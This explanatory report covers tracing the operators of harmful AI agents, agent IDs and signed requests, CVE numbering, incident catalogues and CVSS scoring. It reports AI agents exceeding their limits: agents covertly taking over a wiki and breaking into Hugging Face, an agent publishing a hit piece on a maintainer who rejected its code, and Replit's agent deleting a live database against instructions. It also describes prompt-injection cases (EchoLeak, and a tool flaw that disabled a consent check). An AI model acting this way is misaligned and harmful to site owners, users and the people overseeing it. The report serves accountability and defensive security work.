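| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the episode |

The researchers, who call themselves the Nightingale Collective, had searched the open internet for agents after the Hugging Face break-in. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and then had to work out who was behind them.

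The agents signed their edits with more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Names like these suggest a connection to OpenAI but prove little, since anybody can type a company's name into a wiki. The number of names doesn't show how many agents there were either, because, as Simon points out, nobody authenticated the names.

About 98.5% of the edits came from IP addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service. A registry search for one of these addresses leads to Microsoft, which rents machines to many customers. OpenAI is one of them, so the addresses were consistent with the names but did not confirm them.

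The visits from OpenAI's network were a better clue, because nobody outside the company would normally use those addresses. The visitors browsed like people, and the editing stopped the next day. The most likely explanation is that somebody at OpenAI found the wiki and shut the agents down, although the visits alone show only that somebody there looked at it. OpenAI's acknowledgement then settled who had run the agents.

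The moderator could in principle have got an answer in June by writing to Microsoft's abuse desk, which could have looked up the customer. But edits to a dormant wiki look like ordinary spam, and a volunteer who deletes spam has little reason to investigate each sender. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), one of several duplicate entries in a public database, dates the case to spring 2024, which could have misled anyone who looked it up later about when it happened.

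### Why the counts of other sites differed

The first report traced about 18,000 posts, a small share of them on other sites. More sites turned up within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to a volunteer group that traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

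Others reached different totals. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported at least a dozen new sites. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed findings from six investigators or groups for the Reuters article *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective counted 23. Everyone who spoke to Reuters agreed that there were more than 10.

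Some investigators looked for the same string of text on DseWiki and another site at around the same time. Others looked for similar usernames, or for work on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. An identical string is much stronger evidence than a shared topic, because a student may also want to know about cancer in Iowa. Many finds consisted of only a handful of posts, so a small change in the standard of proof could add or remove several sites.

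Matching text can show that the same group of agents probably posted on two sites, but even with better searching it can't show who ran them. Some of the trails led to Azure addresses. According to Axios, most of the newly found sites had not led to any company.

The owners of the affected sites were hard to find too. Reuters got no answer from the owners of a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, two personal websites belonging to Polish tech workers and a hobby site about text editors. Its reporters couldn't reach DseWiki's operator either, but they reached Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts it and five other affected wikis. On 9 September, four days after OpenAI's acknowledgement, they reported that the company had not contacted him.

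OpenAI said it was still notifying parties that its models had affected less significantly. It had classed the wiki activity as a research matter, whereas the Hugging Face break-in had gone through its security incident process. A company can know exactly which sites its agents used and still not tell the site owners if notifying them isn't anyone's job.

### An owner who stayed anonymous

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh had to deal with an agent that no company ran. He is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. An OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to the project through GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set the task aside for beginners. The agent then researched him and published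 a 1,100-word attack on his character.

In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh reports that the agent was still active days after the attack and nobody had claimed it. With a reader's help, Shambaugh collected its public activity on GitHub and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, publishing the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't help show whose software it was.

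He therefore asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. To prove ownership, a claimant would send him a unique key in a private message and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Only someone who controlled the accounts could do both, and they would not have to give their name.

The owner came forward anonymously and, according to Shambaugh, described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the owner switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything it did. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards and did not explain why.

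Shambaugh couldn't verify any of this, and he had no logs beyond the agent's public activity. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the owner had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had been posing as an agent. He asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account later became inactive. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry doesn't include the name of the operator or the model.

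Shambaugh called the agent untraceable, which was true for him but less true for GitHub. GitHub has an email address for every account and can see where users log in from. It could probably have forwarded a message to the owner on the first day. The makers of OpenClaw could have done much less because, as UNU explains, the program stores an agent's memory on the owner's disk.

### Identifiers for running agents

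*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), written before OpenClaw existed, proposed an identifier for each instance of an AI system, somewhat like an aircraft's tail number. An instance is roughly one copy of the system working for one user, with its own history of what both have done.

The organisation that runs the system for users would issue the ID. In the simplest version, the ID has one part that is the same for every instance of the system and another that is unique to each instance. It also contains or links to information such as a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started this one or that it started. The agent sends the ID with its requests to websites and other services.

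Suppose an agent floods several discussion forums with spam. Each forum blocks the agent's ID and reports it to the organisation that issued it. After several complaints about the same ID, that organisation looks up the user and can shut the agent down. Without an ID, each forum could still block an account or a network address, but it would be harder to notice that all the complaints were about one agent. If the accounting firm and the dentist had an ID in their logs, they could tell immediately whether the same agent had visited both.

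Outsiders also need to know whom to contact about an ID. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within the issuer's domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A host's internal customer number is useless to an outsider unless the ID also identifies the host.

Someone could also forge an ID by altering it on its way to a website, inventing one in another organisation's name, or attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can deal with the first two. To prevent the third, the issuer has to tie the ID to the agent's outputs. Chan and colleagues warn that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation, because a forged one could lead investigators to an innocent user.

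An ID doesn't have to contain anyone's name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a separate step called identity binding, in which somebody checks the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions, much as a vehicle registry links a number plate to a driver. Instance IDs and identity binding are research proposals, and the 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments. The web standards that engineers were drafting in 2026 identify the service behind an agent, which is a simpler task.

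### Signed web requests

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026) of Cloudflare and Google, is the most advanced of these drafts. It is meant to replace the clues that websites use today. A program can put any name in its requests, and a cloud address may lead only to the company that rents out the machine, as it did on DseWiki.

In their protocol, an agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address it controls. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address. A website that receives a request fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the website can record the address in its logs and use it to recognise, limit or block the agent. Signatures expire, preferably within 24 hours, so that someone who copies a request can't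 reuse it for long.

A victim with such a log could look up the web address and contact whoever controls it. But the draft warns that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. A provider can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

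Companies adopted the method before there was a standard. A working group of the IETF, which writes internet standards, took up the draft as its first document only in September 2026, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* reports that by then OpenAI was signing its ChatGPT agent's requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai were checking signatures for websites, though it still calls the method niche on the open web. CHEQ, another company in the field, says Shopify announced support in May and Google began signing in June.

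A signature may also lead to an intermediary. One of the first services in Cloudflare's *The age of agents* is Browserbase, which rents out browsers for other people's agents. A victim who traced its signature would reach Browserbase, which would then have to find the customer.

Signatures would probably not have helped DseWiki's moderator. The agents there were doing OpenAI's internal research tasks, which are separate from the ChatGPT product. The wiki also ran on very old software that is unlikely to have checked or stored signatures.

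### Registries of agents

A web address is easier to use if it comes with contact details. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each provider publish a card with its agent's name, purpose, expected traffic and keys. The card can also list email addresses or other contacts, which is the part a victim would want, but these are optional.

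A registry in this proposal is a list of links to such cards. Anyone can publish a registry, and PPC Land notes that a website can import several at once. Registry operators may keep their lists private, in which case the accounting firm couldn't search them. The draft has no procedure for checking that a contact address works or that anyone answers it, so the contacts could become neglected, as the abuse mailboxes did.

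The June 2026 version of the document was an early draft that would expire on 12 December unless renewed. Its privacy section began with "TODO" and otherwise contained only brief advice to registry operators about access logs. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but objects that the current system lets Cloudflare decide which agents are recognized. A company that screens traffic for many websites can seriously harm an honest agent by leaving it off a list.

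### Which owners these methods would find

These methods help most when a company runs the agent, even if other vendors supply its parts. The ID or signature leads to the company, which can look up the user. It won't show whether the model, the software or a tool caused the failure, but it gives investigators a place to start. An owner who combines models from several providers is harder to trace. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that a user could build a new system on several companies' instances without any of the companies detecting it. MJ Rathbun's owner did something similar by switching between providers.

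If thousands of unconnected people run the same program, its maintainers can number every copy, but the numbers are of little use unless the maintainers also know who has each copy. Hosts can identify owners more easily because they have their customers' billing details. For agents that people run on their own computers, Chan and colleagues leave the details to future work and suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free security certificates to websites. But Let's Encrypt only checks that the applicant controls a domain name, so a similar service for agents could issue thousands of valid IDs without learning how to contact any of the owners.

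The past incidents of one copy wouldn't reveal much either. In the hypothetical case, each owner makes 20 runs a day and one run in 50,000 is harmful, so an average owner would see a harmful run about once every seven years. Nearly every copy would have no past incidents. Investigators would have to group reports by the part of the ID that all copies share, and the maintainers could supply that part without knowing who the owners are.

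When the owner is unknown, an ID helps only if somebody required it before the harm occurred. Chan and colleagues expect many of these requirements to come from online platforms, because customers may prefer services where a real person is responsible. GitHub, for example, could ask for a verified contact before it lets an agent submit code. A website that accepts visitors without accounts has less power to require identification. It can slow down or refuse agents that carry no ID, but an agent using an ordinary browser may look like a person.

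An agent that nobody controls may have no ID, or an old one that leads to the person who first started it. That person may be able to explain what the agent was supposed to do but unable to stop it, so somebody else would have to cut off its access.

### The privacy objection

If every agent can be traced to a person, people lose some of the anonymity they now have online. Chan and colleagues treat this as a serious concern in both papers. Whistleblowers might keep quiet, and people with unpopular ideas might face harassment at home. Even an ID without a name could reveal a lot, because websites could use it like a cookie to track an agent from site to site and infer what its owner reads and buys. Criminals could steal the database that links IDs to users, and governments could demand it.

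One reply is to require IDs only where agents can do serious harm, such as when they make large payments or contact people. The 2024 paper says that agents without IDs should still be able to use services, perhaps more slowly. Another reply is to leave the owner's identity with a trusted intermediary, which would reveal it only in certain circumstances, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The intermediary could also confirm that a real person is responsible without saying who. Fewer organisations would then know the owner's name, but thieves and governments could still go after the intermediary's database.

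Responders may not need the owner's name in the first hours. The accounting firm needs the owner to stop the agent and keep the trace, and an intermediary could forward that request, as registrars forward messages to the hidden owners of domain names. Shambaugh got an explanation and a copy of the agent's instructions from someone whose name he never learned. He had also found clues to the owner's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt.

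An owner can ignore a forwarded message, and the firm would still need the owner's name to claim the cost of its lost files. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to ask an intermediary for that name, and under what conditions.

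## Vulnerability databases and the naming of failures

Finding one agent's owner settles one case, but it doesn't show whether the same failure happened elsewhere. Ordinary software had a similar problem until 1999, when security engineers began giving each known weakness a shared name.

### One hole with three names

*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical work for the American government. Mann and Christey tried to combine security tools from several suppliers, but each tool had its own list of weaknesses. They give the example of a 1991 hole in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, that let outsiders reach files by guessing the codes that identify them. One company's database called the hole "nfs-guess", a rival's scanner called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and CERT had covered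 it with other holes in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Only someone who read all three descriptions could tell that they overlapped.

Mann and Christey couldn't tell how many NFS security holes existed or which product covered them best, because one scanner ran 13 tests for NFS problems while searches of two other databases returned 20 and 4 entries.

Translating directly between every pair of n vulnerability databases requires n(n−1)/2 tables, or 45 for ten databases. If every database refers to one common list instead, ten tables are enough. This loses some precision, because an entry in one database may cover several items on the list or only part of one. Mann and Christey therefore suggested marking whether an entry equals, includes or merely overlaps with an item.

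"Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities" proposed a list containing only a unique name for each vulnerability and a description that distinguishes it from the others. MITRE had tried to record exactly which operating systems each vulnerability affected, but gave up because it couldn't find the information and testing would have taken too much work. Every extra field would also give people something else to disagree about. The paper noted that chemists had a plain list of 33 elements more than 80 years before Mendeleev published his table. It also suggested that a neutral authority might have to settle disputes, since many of the existing lists belonged to competing companies.

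MITRE published the first version of the list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), that September. According to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000), security companies immediately announced products that used its names.

### How a vulnerability gets its number

GCVE, a European vulnerability database, has a recent entry, CVE-2026-78379, for a weakness in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's collection of tools for AI agents. One of the tools runs Python code after asking a person for consent. Another, batch, passes calls to other tools. An attacker who could influence the agent's prompt could send a call through batch with a setting that switched off the consent question. GCVE advises users to upgrade to version 0.8.5 or later.

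Someone who finds such a weakness asks a CVE numbering authority (CNA) for an identifier. MITRE runs the programme, but the CNAs assign identifiers within their own fields. They include software vendors, open-source projects, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties. The programme had 480 CNAs in autumn 2025, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025).

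The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the first chance to assign a number to the CNA whose field best fits the case, usually the vendor. If the vulnerability is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't respond for 72 hours, a higher-level body must decide whether the vulnerability is real and, if so, have another CNA assign the number.

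The CNA first checks that the report describes a vulnerability, meaning a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It then counts the vulnerabilities, mainly by asking whether a vendor could fix one problem without fixing the other. Two errors that cause harm only in combination share one number. Ten products that contain the same faulty code also share one, but if the programmers of ten products each made a similar mistake in their own code, each product gets its own number. If the CNA can't tell whether two problems need separate fixes, it should assign a single number.

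The finished record must identify at least one affected product, by version, date or similar details, and give the type of weakness, a description and a public source. It should list any fixed versions, but a vulnerability can have a number before anyone has a fix. The CNA has 72 hours to publish the record after making the number public.

CNAs normally record the type of weakness using a separate list called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CVE identifier refers to one particular vulnerability, whereas a CWE number refers to a kind of mistake that many programmers make. The Amazon weakness belongs to the class for software that puts input into a model's prompt without making it safe. According to the guidance for this class, which the Luxembourg response team CIRCL reproduces, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in outside sources may belong elsewhere, so two prompt injections can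 end up in different classes.

The record also goes to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NIST's analysts have traditionally added a severity score and standardised product names, which a company's scanner needs to match the record with the software on its computers.

### A catalogue under strain

CVE depends on a single sponsor. In April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that the American government's funding for CVE would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, while several board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, that could end the programme's dependence on one government. A year later CISA was still the only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

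The scare strengthened the case for alternatives. In May 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Vulnerability Database, which a 2022 directive had already required. It has its own numbers but takes much of its content from CVE. CIRCL went further with GCVE, a decentralised system in which participating organisations assign numbers without asking a central body. To stay compatible with CVE, GCVE reserves one prefix for existing CVE identifiers, so the Amazon weakness is also GCVE-0-2026-78379. But if two organisations number the same weakness independently, it has two names again, and somebody has to do the matching that Mann and Christey wanted to avoid.

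In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back its analysis of new records in the NVD, and thousands of entries soon had no score or product names. In 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every entry in full. It now gives priority to weaknesses that attackers already exploit and to software that is especially important to the federal government. Other entries still appear in the database, often with only the information the CNA supplied.

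Meanwhile, the workload is growing. The workshop notes report 46,959 new records in the year to autumn 2025, and AI tools are making weaknesses easier to find.

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on the subject in July. Notes from the CVE Program (2026) record complaints about duplicates, false positives and long machine-written reports. Daniel Larson of CISA said AI tools were finding weaknesses in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the CVE number. Jerry Gamblin, of the security company Empirical Security, objected to talk of an apocalypse. CVE is a system for naming vulnerabilities, and a longer list partly reflects more organisations reporting what they find. Gamblin's colleague Ben Edwards saw signs of recent growth in published records but warned against judging AI's effect from anecdotes alone.

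The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month pilot that would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to weaknesses they find in other companies' products. The pilot's conditions include human validation and evidence that others can reproduce. If the vendor is a CNA, the company must leave the numbering to the vendor. Otherwise, it must give the vendor 72 hours to choose a CNA. Reports of agents' behavioural failures would often lack reproducible evidence, and the people who check CVE reports have little time for harder cases.

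### Agent failures under the CVE rules

The programme's rules don't exclude AI, and they forbid CNAs to accept or reject a case solely because of the technology involved. But the people who run the programme have struggled to agree on what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that a working group was still drafting the programme's position in January 2025. A survey on which cases deserved a CVE number gave "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program (2025). By October the working group had drafted a guide for companies that release AI products. The group told the CVE Board that most problems arise in the applications built around models rather than in the models themselves. The August 2026 rules contain no separate test for AI.

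NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, argues that models don't belong in CVE because most attacks on them exploit the way a model is expected to behave. It allows a possible exception for models deliberately poisoned during training, since the altered model is a specific file that people can track. NVIDIA has an interest in keeping models off a public list of weaknesses, but CVE's rules partly support its view. Getting past an inherently imperfect safeguard usually doesn't count as a vulnerability under those rules, which probably excludes many jailbreaks.

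A weakness called EchoLeak does fit in a vulnerability database, even though it involves a model following the wrong instructions. In June 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could email hidden instructions to someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to the user's mail and documents. When the user later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email, followed the instructions and leaked private data. The user didn't have to click on anything in the email. EchoLeak has an attacker, an affected product and a loss of confidentiality. Pustozerova and colleagues list it as CVE-2025-32711, alongside several other agent weaknesses with CVE identifiers. Microsoft could fix it on its own servers, without asking customers to install anything.

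In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with no attacker involved. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) reports that the agent acted during a code freeze and despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A generous CVE Numbering Authority could still argue for assigning a CVE number, because the programme's definition of a vulnerability includes "conditions or behaviors" that allow a violation of security policy, and deleting a database makes it less available. However, the definition also requires a weakness that someone can exploit, and nobody exploited anything here.

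Replit responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones. A CNA could have treated the missing separation as an unsafe default setting and given it a CVE number, which would have helped customers. But that number would cover only the missing separation. The agent's tendency to ignore instructions would still have no name, and it might cause harm in another product that lacks a different safeguard.

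In the hypothetical case, the number of CVE identifiers would depend on the cause. If a mistake in the agent program leads to the deletions, one identifier is enough. If the models cause them, the CNA has to ask whether programmers can use the models safely. If they can, by making the agent request approval before it deletes anything, every agent program that leaves out this step would get its own identifier. If approval doesn't help, perhaps because owners click "yes" without reading, the fault lies with the models. They don't share code, so there could be three identifiers. The CNA can't choose between these answers until somebody has found the cause, but the victims need a common name for the failure much earlier, so that investigators can compare their cases.

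Under the rules, CNAs are also not to number weaknesses in products that were never available to the public. This would exclude a model that a developer uses only in its own tests, and several of the worst incidents of summer 2026 began in such tests. The weaknesses that the agents exploited in other companies' software could still get numbers. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, but its assignment policy covers only technical security weaknesses discovered outside its standard internal security processes (OpenAI, 2025).

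### Catalogues of incidents

Other catalogues record events, so an entry doesn't need an attacker or a fixable fault. Kumar and colleagues compare several of these catalogues.

| Catalogue | What one entry describes | Main sources | Does it require details of how an agent acted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident, with the reports about it grouped underneath | Public reports | No, but optional fields cover autonomy and causes |
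| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard | Groups of news articles | No |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Public sources collected by hand | No |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign or weakness | Public sources, each with a supporting quotation | Yes, as far as the source gives them |

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is closer to CVE because it numbers weaknesses in AI systems, but it also covers ethical and performance failures that CVE leaves out. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database and the Agent Incident Registry focus on agents.

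To build the Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, news reports and legal records, and collected 602 candidates. They looked for duplicates by checking for the same identifier, source or quotation, a matching vendor and date, or a similar title, and a curator reviewed every suggested match. Merging the 115 duplicates, nearly one in five candidates, left 487 records, each with a permanent number. The team left out a further 52 leads because it couldn't retrieve a supporting source.

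| How the event became known | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The Registry classifies EchoLeak as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer, and the Replit deletion as real harm. CVE would treat EchoLeak as the clearer case of a vulnerability.

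The 92 failures without an adversary are the nearest thing here to a list of behavioural failures, but only 38 concern a generative AI system that itself took the action. Another 44 involve autonomous systems without generative AI, mostly physical machines. Even so, these cases reveal a gap in testing. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for agents, puts an attacker's instruction into every test, so it doesn't test whether an agent would delete a database unprompted.

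### Why the Registry can't give failure rates

Among the Registry's records in which a generative system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involve real harm, against 8% of those about assistants. This may be evidence that autonomy is dangerous, but the figures are easy to misread because the two groups of records come from different kinds of source. Disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve real harm, make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants and only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents.

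A few busy publishers also have a large effect on the share of records that involve real harm. That share is 24% across all 336 records in which a generative system acted, but it rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that supplied the most records.

A failure rate is the number of harmful runs divided by the number of all runs. Public reports cover only some of the harmful runs and don't show the total, because hardly anyone reports a run that went well. In the hypothetical case, about 1,460 of 73 million runs a year are harmful. Most of those harmful runs would probably never become public. If one newspaper covered them all in a single story, the Registry might contain one record, the same as for a failure that happened once.

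The labels are less certain than the counts. One curator assigned or settled them, and a second person reviewed them but could see the first person's choices. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge. Because the sources leave out so much, it is unclear in 390 of the 487 records whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in all 487.

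### One wiki in three OECD entries

When nobody merges duplicate entries, a database can give conflicting accounts of the same incident. The OECD monitor has at least three entries for the takeover of DseWiki, each with an AI-generated summary. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* says the events started in May 2023. Another entry puts them in spring 2024 but also counts more than 15,000 edits. A third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, gives no date, counts more than 18,000 messages and includes the attack on Hugging Face. The two dated entries list the general public as the affected group, while the undated one lists business.

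The agents made their first edits on 24 May 2026. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page has the correct date and a single entry, Incident 1668, with three reports. Someone who relied on the OECD monitor could conclude that OpenAI's agents had taken over German wikis in two different years, both well before the real event.

Two further entries cover the Hugging Face attack. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) combines it with a breach at another company, Modal, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) combines it with an attack on OpenAI. In Mann and Christey's terms, the two dated wiki entries are equal, and the undated one includes them and overlaps with both Hugging Face entries. The monitor would be much more useful if it marked these relations.

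A shared number would have brought the entries together, so that an editor could notice the contradictory dates and check them against the wiki's edit history. When one vulnerability has several CVE numbers, the CNA keeps one, considering which came first and which people use most, and marks the others as rejected with an explanation. Anyone who looks up a rejected number can see that it is no longer valid.

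### Naming a failure before anyone knows its cause

Mann and Christey's original proposal may suit behavioural failures better than today's CVE record. Each entry needed a name and a description, but no product, cause or fix. Under such a scheme, the accounting firm's case could get a provisional number the day it was reported. An editor could later merge it with the dentist's case if both had the same cause, or split a number that turned out to cover two failures. CVE's rules already allow both changes.

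The description would be the hard part. "An agent deleted a shared folder" fits so many cases that numbering it would be of very little use. Mann and Christey used bears to illustrate this problem. People can usefully talk about bears, grizzly bears or Kodiak bears, but a list needs one level of detail. For software, they could copy the level that existing security tools used. Agents' behavioural failures have no such agreed level, and an editor would need to know at least the program, the model, the tools the agent called and what it was doing just before the harm, while a victim usually knows none of this.

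Someone would also have to assign the numbers, preferably an organisation that doesn't sell agents or products to secure them. If it wrongly merged the accounting firm's case with the dentist's, engineers at one company could spend weeks looking for a fault in another company's model, but if it kept the cases entirely separate, people might miss the pattern. The safest course is probably to give each case its own number and mark the two as possibly related until an owner produces a trace.

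## Severity scores and failures that occur only sometimes

Once the accounting firm's case has a number, a response team must decide whether to work on it before the other cases in its queue. Security teams constantly make such choices because they can't fix everything. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of over 600 security professionals in which 67% felt they lacked the time to deal with all their vulnerabilities.

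### Four ways to rank vulnerabilities

| Tool | What it tells a responder | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | How bad the vulnerability is | A score from 0 to 10 |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | How likely attackers are to exploit it in the next 30 days | A probability, updated daily |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue | Whether attackers have already exploited it | On the list or not |
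| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | What to do about it | A recommended action |

FIRST, the forum of response teams, maintains CVSS and EPSS. EPSS uses a machine-learning model trained on past attacks. The model's inputs include the vendor, the vulnerability's age and whether anyone has published code that exploits it.

CISA's KEV catalogue is short enough for a small team to follow. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had 984 entries in August 2023, about 0.5% of all CVE entries. *CISA KEV 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November.

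Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed SSVC in 2019 as a decision tree. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions:

- Have attackers exploited the vulnerability, or is a method for doing so public?
- Would an attacker gain partial or total control?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- How much would it harm the organisation's work and the public?

The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" means fixing the vulnerability on the normal update schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and telling the organisation's leaders. Other roles use different trees, because a vendor decides whether to write a patch, an owner decides whether to install it, and a coordinator decides whether to warn the public.

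In June 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to set patching deadlines by risk instead of treating all vulnerabilities equally (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). The deadline depends on whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the vulnerability, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control it gives them (Heaton, 2026, *CISA has stopped sending the weekly vulnerability list. Read this one instead*). In the worst case, an agency has three days to patch and must also check for a break-in. Other cases get 14 or 60 days, and the mildest can wait for the next planned upgrade. In September CISA stopped sending its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities, which had sorted them by severity.

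### Working out a CVSS score

Suppose a flaw in a server program lets anyone on the internet read, change and delete everything on the server, without needing a password or a user's mistake. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* assigns a number to each of these properties.

| Property | Value for this flaw | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
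| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |

An eighth property, scope, covers whether the damage crosses into systems that somebody else controls. Here it doesn't, so the calculation is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87

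Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76. FIRST always rounds up to the next tenth, so the base score is 9.8, which counts as critical. Each further loss adds less, because the bracket in the impact formula equals 0.56 for one high loss, 0.81 for two and 0.91 for three.

The constants in the formula come from expert judgment. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, and the accounting firm Deloitte helped adjust the formula until its results roughly matched those levels.

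Version 4.0, published in November 2023, replaced the formula with a ranking. This version allows about 15 million combinations of answers, too many for experts to compare. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the working group divided the combinations into 270 sets and had experts judge which of two sets was worse. The group turned these judgments into a single order with Elo, the method that ranks chess players by the games they win. It then spread the ordered sets over the scale from 0 to 10.

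The new version also separates damage to the vulnerable system from damage to other systems, and uses labels to show what went into a score, such as CVSS-B for the base properties alone. FIRST warns that a base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk, but many companies do.

### How far scorers agree

Critics have long complained that nobody justified the CVSS version 3 formula. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* found that the formula's scores differed from those of the closest scoring system fully consistent with expert opinion by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The formula therefore captures its maintainers' opinions well, but this doesn't show that those opinions predict real damage.

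People disagree more about the answers they put into the formula. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users score common types of vulnerability. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same types again, and 68% of those 59 gave different severity ratings from their first. In the main survey, 85% found CVSS inconsistent, though 80% thought it useful.

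NIST also checks how often other organisations' answers match its own. Patchstack, a security company, matched NIST on 228 of 320 answers (71.3%) in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Patchstack as of 04/02/2026* (2026). Another company, VulnCheck, matched on 96.9% in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 01/01/2026* (2026). Such differences can change a vulnerability's severity rating. For CVE-2022-40218, Patchstack recorded no loss of confidentiality and low losses of integrity and availability, which gives a medium score of 6.5. NIST saw no reason to assume limited damage, and its answers give a critical score.

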